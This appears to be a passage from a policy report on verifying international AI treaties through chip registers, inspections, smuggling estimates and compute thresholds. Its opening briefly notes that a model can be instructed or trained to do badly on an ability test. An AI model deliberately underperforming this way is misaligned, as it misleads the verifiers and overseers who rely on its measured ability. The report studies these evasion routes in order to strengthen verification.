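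No published study appears to give error rates for estimating training computation from a model's ability. The two are correlated across a very wide range, so a model far better than anything a legal run has produced would deserve an investigation. But enforcing a treaty requires distinguishing a run just above the threshold from one just below it. Distillation makes that harder, since a small model can acquire much of its ability from a larger one. A developer can also instruct or train a model to do badly on a test.

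### A model that never leaves the building

Lineage tests and ability tests both require some contact with the model. A laboratory might use its best model only for its own research, and a ministry might use one only to find flaws in foreign software. If the ministry exploited those flaws in an attack, the victims would have no model to test, and skilled people could have carried out the same attack without one.

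Finishing the run also removes most of the physical evidence. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 740 days takes about 3,900 H100s and 6.3 megawatts. A finished model with 100 billion weights fits in the memory of three H100s, which draw about 5 kilowatts with cooling. The operator can return the other chips to lawful work. Outsiders who missed the run would then be looking for a few servers doing ordinary inference.

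A nuclear weapons laboratory can't keep a test private in this way. Even if it wants the results only for its own designers, the explosion shakes the ground, and others can detect the shaking.

Evidence about an in-house model is most likely to come from a person, although *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear. If an employee smuggled out the weights, other governments could measure the model's ability and compare it with the laboratory's known models. A match would support the employee's story. But the host could reply that somebody else had trained the model, or that the run had stayed below the limit, and the weights alone would not disprove either claim. Internal documents would be more useful, but governments would have to decide whether they were genuine.

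Hashes stored on the chips would help more, because they would remain after the model was moved elsewhere. But they would exist only if the run had used chips that already had the monitoring software, and a government planning a secret run would have good reason to avoid those chips.

### Evidence that fades and evidence that stays put

If inspectors arrive 100 days after a suspected nuclear test, less than a 500,000th of the xenon-133 is left, and about 0.3 percent of the xenon-131m. They would also look for argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion hit calcium in the surrounding ground. Its half-life is 35 days, so 14 percent remains. After another year, almost none of these gases would be left. The tester can't control how fast they decay, and can't be sure beforehand that they will stay underground.

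The records of a training run are as readable after 100 days as on the first day, and could still be in ten years. They also show far more than xenon does, including the run's size, data and method. But the host keeps them and can delete them within minutes. Governments could discourage deletion by requiring developers to deposit hashes of their records abroad during training, and by treating missing records as a violation in themselves. This would not work for an undeclared run, because there would be no deposited hashes to show that records were missing.

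## Counting chips instead of detecting runs

When a training run is over, its operator can delete the records, but the chips still exist. Many people who write about AI treaties therefore want governments to monitor the world's stock of AI chips instead of looking for training runs. Their argument has four steps:

1. A large training run needs thousands of advanced chips.
2. Only a few companies can make these chips.
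3. Chips are solid objects that last for years, so inspectors can count them.
4. Governments can therefore follow each chip from the factory to a declared facility and check there how its operator uses it.

If chip counting works, no undeclared group of chips is large enough to carry out a secret training run, so nobody has to detect one from outside.

### Accounting for chips like plutonium

Counting chips resembles the way the IAEA keeps track of nuclear material more than it resembles seismology. A seismic station waits for an event, while an inspector with a ledger compares what is in the building with what should be there:

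missing = stock at the start + deliveries − removals − stock at the end

A data centre that starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 5,000 and ships out 3,000 should end it with 22,000. If inspectors count 21,900, the operator has to explain where the other hundred went. The shortfall is a warning even if nobody has trained anything with the missing chips yet.

Chips are in one respect easier to count than plutonium, because they come in whole numbers and can have serial numbers. Some plutonium is in liquids and powders that inspectors have to measure, so the measured amount never exactly matches the records. But plutonium gives off radiation that instruments can detect, whereas a crate of AI chips looks much like a crate of other electronics.

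*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also borrows the IAEA's basic bargain, in which countries may keep using the technology if they let inspectors check that the use is permitted. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Chip inspectors would need similar equipment, because without it an operator could move chips between sites and have them counted twice.

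### Why track chips and not data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends monitoring both chips and data centres but relying mainly on chips. One reason is that a government with enough chips could probably hide them in groups of 5,000 and use distributed training across the groups. Each group would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes but less than satellites can reliably detect. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before, so a given amount of computation needs less and less power.

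Another reason is that most data centres have little to do with AI. A 2024 estimate put AI's share of their electricity use below 20 percent. Inspectors who visited every large data centre would waste much of their time, and some of the buildings would contain classified government networks that no country wants inspectors to see.

Fewer than 20 factories make the chips needed for AI training. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on those processors, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. A monitor could watch all of these places, but could not watch every building that might house a few thousand chips.

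### What the draft agreement would require

The draft agreement combines limits on training with a limit on unregistered chips.

| Activity | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Further training of an existing model | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Training that needs advance approval and monitoring | Above 10²² FLOP |
| Keeping chips outside declared facilities | At most 16 H100-equivalents in one place or linked together |

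The limit on chips is meant to make the limits on training hard to break. By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s using eight-bit numbers and running at half their peak speed would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, they would take five years to reach 10²⁴.

Under the plan, governments would monitor every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters of 16 to 100 would take up to two years, although the treaty text allows only 120 days for all of them. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters would move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely.

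Each country would then update its register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making chips.

A complete register would not prevent an open violation. A country that expelled the inspectors could start training at once on its declared chips, and a million H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that destroying the chips and their factories might delay such a country by a decade or more, but accepts the risk of keeping them so that people can go on using existing AI. It relies instead on the threat that other countries would disable the data centres,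 which is easier when they know where the chips are.

### Which part of the system fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten offer a way to compare such plans. Their principle is that somebody must control any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement. The table gives a test of success for each of their three tasks.

| Task | Success means | As a violation takes less computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
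| Prevent escape from control | No monitored facility breaks the agreement | Costs rise, but the methods still work |
| Prevent uncontrolled acquisition | Every new chip goes to a monitored facility | The methods work until secret chip factories become feasible |
| Detect hidden capacity | No existing group of chips large enough for a violation stays hidden | Fails first |

Monitoring known facilities has no obvious enforcement breaking point (a size below which it stops working), because inspectors can cut the power if they can't tell what the chips are doing. Similarly, if governments can't track new chips, they could halt production at a handful of factories as a last resort.

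The search for hidden chips has no such fallback. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. About 100 H100s can run on 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much power too. Yet when they compared eight published proposals, most of the attention went to known facilities.

Under their scheme, if tracking new chips succeeds, governments have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, because no new ones can join the hidden stock.

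The analysis covers only what is technically possible. It does not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which matters most if one of the two governments is the violator.

### Chips sold before an agreement

Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents as traced to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving perhaps a million with no known owner. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

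The limit is weaker than it looks, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell you where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track where chips are or which customers use them. A government could secretly take over chips even when their owner is publicly known.

The uncertainty in the totals is also about as large as the unexplained remainder. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted some of Oracle's chips from the "other" group. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the mistake inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent.

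A treaty body could count chips better than public researchers can because it could demand sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. Even secret government programmes probably bought most of their chips through ordinary suppliers. The draft agreement therefore relies heavily on these records, and would let foreign inspectors check samples of them. It rejects registering only new chips. The danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, so old chips would still matter even though new ones will soon outnumber them.

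### Smuggling

American export controls give an idea of how hard it is to keep track of chips. Since October 2022 the United States has barred the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

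Known cases of suspected chip diversion add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for most of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it counted the chips at Megaspeed's sites. Most of these allegations remain unproven, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

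Epoch AI estimated total smuggling from known cases, which required guessing what share of smuggling is detected. It used a range of 10 to 80 percent, with a middle value of 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A separate estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and the size of their sales, supports the first because it gave a similar total. But the detection range is wide because so little is known about undetected shipments.

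Comparing trade records has also produced evidence of possible smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it could also arise because customs offices classify the same goods differently. Epoch AI published the comparison in September 2026, long after many of the servers had arrived.

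Documents about individual sales reveal far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and institutes bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips over about six months. It also found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the problem.

According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors say that smugglers shipped real servers to China and then used replicas to pass American inspections. This is the most troubling allegation for anyone who plans to count chips, because inspectors would have counted the expected number of servers after the real ones were gone.

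A chip that can prove its identity electronically would be harder to fake. It could hold a secret key and use it to answer messages from servers at known locations. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres from it. But anyone who extracts the key can make another device answer in the chip's place.

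A treaty might prevent smuggling better than export controls, which China has no duty to enforce. Selling smuggled chips is legal there, so smugglers only have to get past officials before the chips arrive. Under the draft agreement, the receiving country would also have to register the chips, and inspectors would track them from the factory. That should stop most private smugglers. It would be less effective against a government that wanted the chips itself, because it would control the customs officers and the police.

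### New factories and gaming chips

A country might try to make its own chips outside the tracked supply chain. China's leading chip designer, Huawei, is the obvious candidate, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is mainly short of fast memory, and without foreign supplies that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028.

Even such a small share can be many chips. If Nvidia sold 15 million H100-equivalents in a year, 4 percent of that would be 600,000. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor Huawei's factories as closely as TSMC's, which is possible only if China joins the agreement. A secret factory is a less immediate concern. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build one for advanced chips today, and that a factory for simpler chips would still be easier to find than the small clusters it supplied.

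Gaming computers are harder to deal with because people already own so many of them. Contributors trained a small model, Pluralis-8B, together on consumer graphics chips. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves such chips out of its analysis. The draft agreement counts the combined computing capacity of any suitable chips that are in one place or work together, so it doesn't have to define an AI chip. Covenant-72B's sites would therefore count as one cluster, but this rule doesn't help inspectors discover that scattered machines are working together.

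Registering every gaming computer would invade many people's privacy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice an attempt to pool very large numbers of these computers. That seems likely if the project needs the public's help, but less likely if it buys the computers and keeps them in its own buildings.

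### What 100,000 hidden chips could train

Suppose 100,000 H100-equivalents never enter the register. They would have cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices. This is 0.5 percent of the stock at the end of 2025, and about 15 percent of Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling into China. In a year they could perform

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ = 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

where the last number on the left is the number of seconds in a year. That is about two and a half times the size of Grok 4's training run. The hidden chips would pass the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours.

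The chips would draw more than 100 megawatts in one building, and satellites would probably reveal the building. An operator could instead divide them among 20 buildings that draw about 6 megawatts each. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, training across 20 sites divides the useful computation by about 1.8, which leaves 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is still more than Grok 4's total, though nobody has published a distributed run close to this size.

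One operator would also have to control the chips. Smuggled chips have gone to many separate buyers, who have little reason to pool them. A government could force these buyers to pool their chips, or could keep some of its own chips out of the first count.

### Does a chip count have a detection threshold?

A detection threshold for a chip count would specify a number of missing chips, and the number that matters depends on the treaty's limit. Among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, training bans start at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

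| Training limit | H100-equivalents that reach it in a year | Share of the stock at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 79 | One in 255,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 790 | One in 25,500 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79,000 | One in 255 |

Estimates from sales figures are too rough for any of these limits, since a single bookkeeping error amounted to one chip in 20. Counting registered chips could be accurate enough. Inspectors can check chips at random, as they do in the search for hidden sites. If 79 chips are missing, checking 3.7 percent of the register gives a 95 percent chance of noticing at least one gap, which means 3,700 checks at a data centre with 100,000 chips. If replicas fool the inspectors half the time, the inspectors need twice as many checks. This is a proper detection threshold, with a size, a probability and a defined area. It may even be more precise than a seismic threshold,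 because the inspectors choose how many chips to check.

Random checks can't reveal chips that were never on the register, because inspectors can't sample a stock they haven't found. Nobody has measured how often a search would find such a stock. Epoch AI assumes that 10 to 80 percent of smuggling eventually becomes known, but learning that chips were smuggled is easier than finding them. A chip count therefore has a detection threshold only for chips that inspectors have tracked from the factory, not for those hidden before the count began. If the tracking worked, the number of tracked chips would grow and the hidden chips would slowly wear out.

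Even for registered chips, the threshold would have to keep falling. The IAEA designs its inspections around the loss of eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, and that amount stays the same from year to year. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, 2,900 chips will be able to do in three years what takes 79,000 today. The draft agreement would therefore also ban research into more efficient training. According to the agreement, progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A register of chips would give no warning of another such invention.
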